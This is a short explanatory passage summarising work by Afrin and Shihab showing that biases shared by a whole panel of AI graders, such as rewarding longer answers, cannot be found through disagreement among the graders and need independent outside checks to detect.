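Developers can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement within a panel. If every grader gives long answers 5 extra points, their scores look the same as they would if long answers really were 5 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires either outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. One stronger grader isn't enough, because its mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks that fail for unrelated reasons, such as a program that verifies the answer exactly and a separate AI grader.
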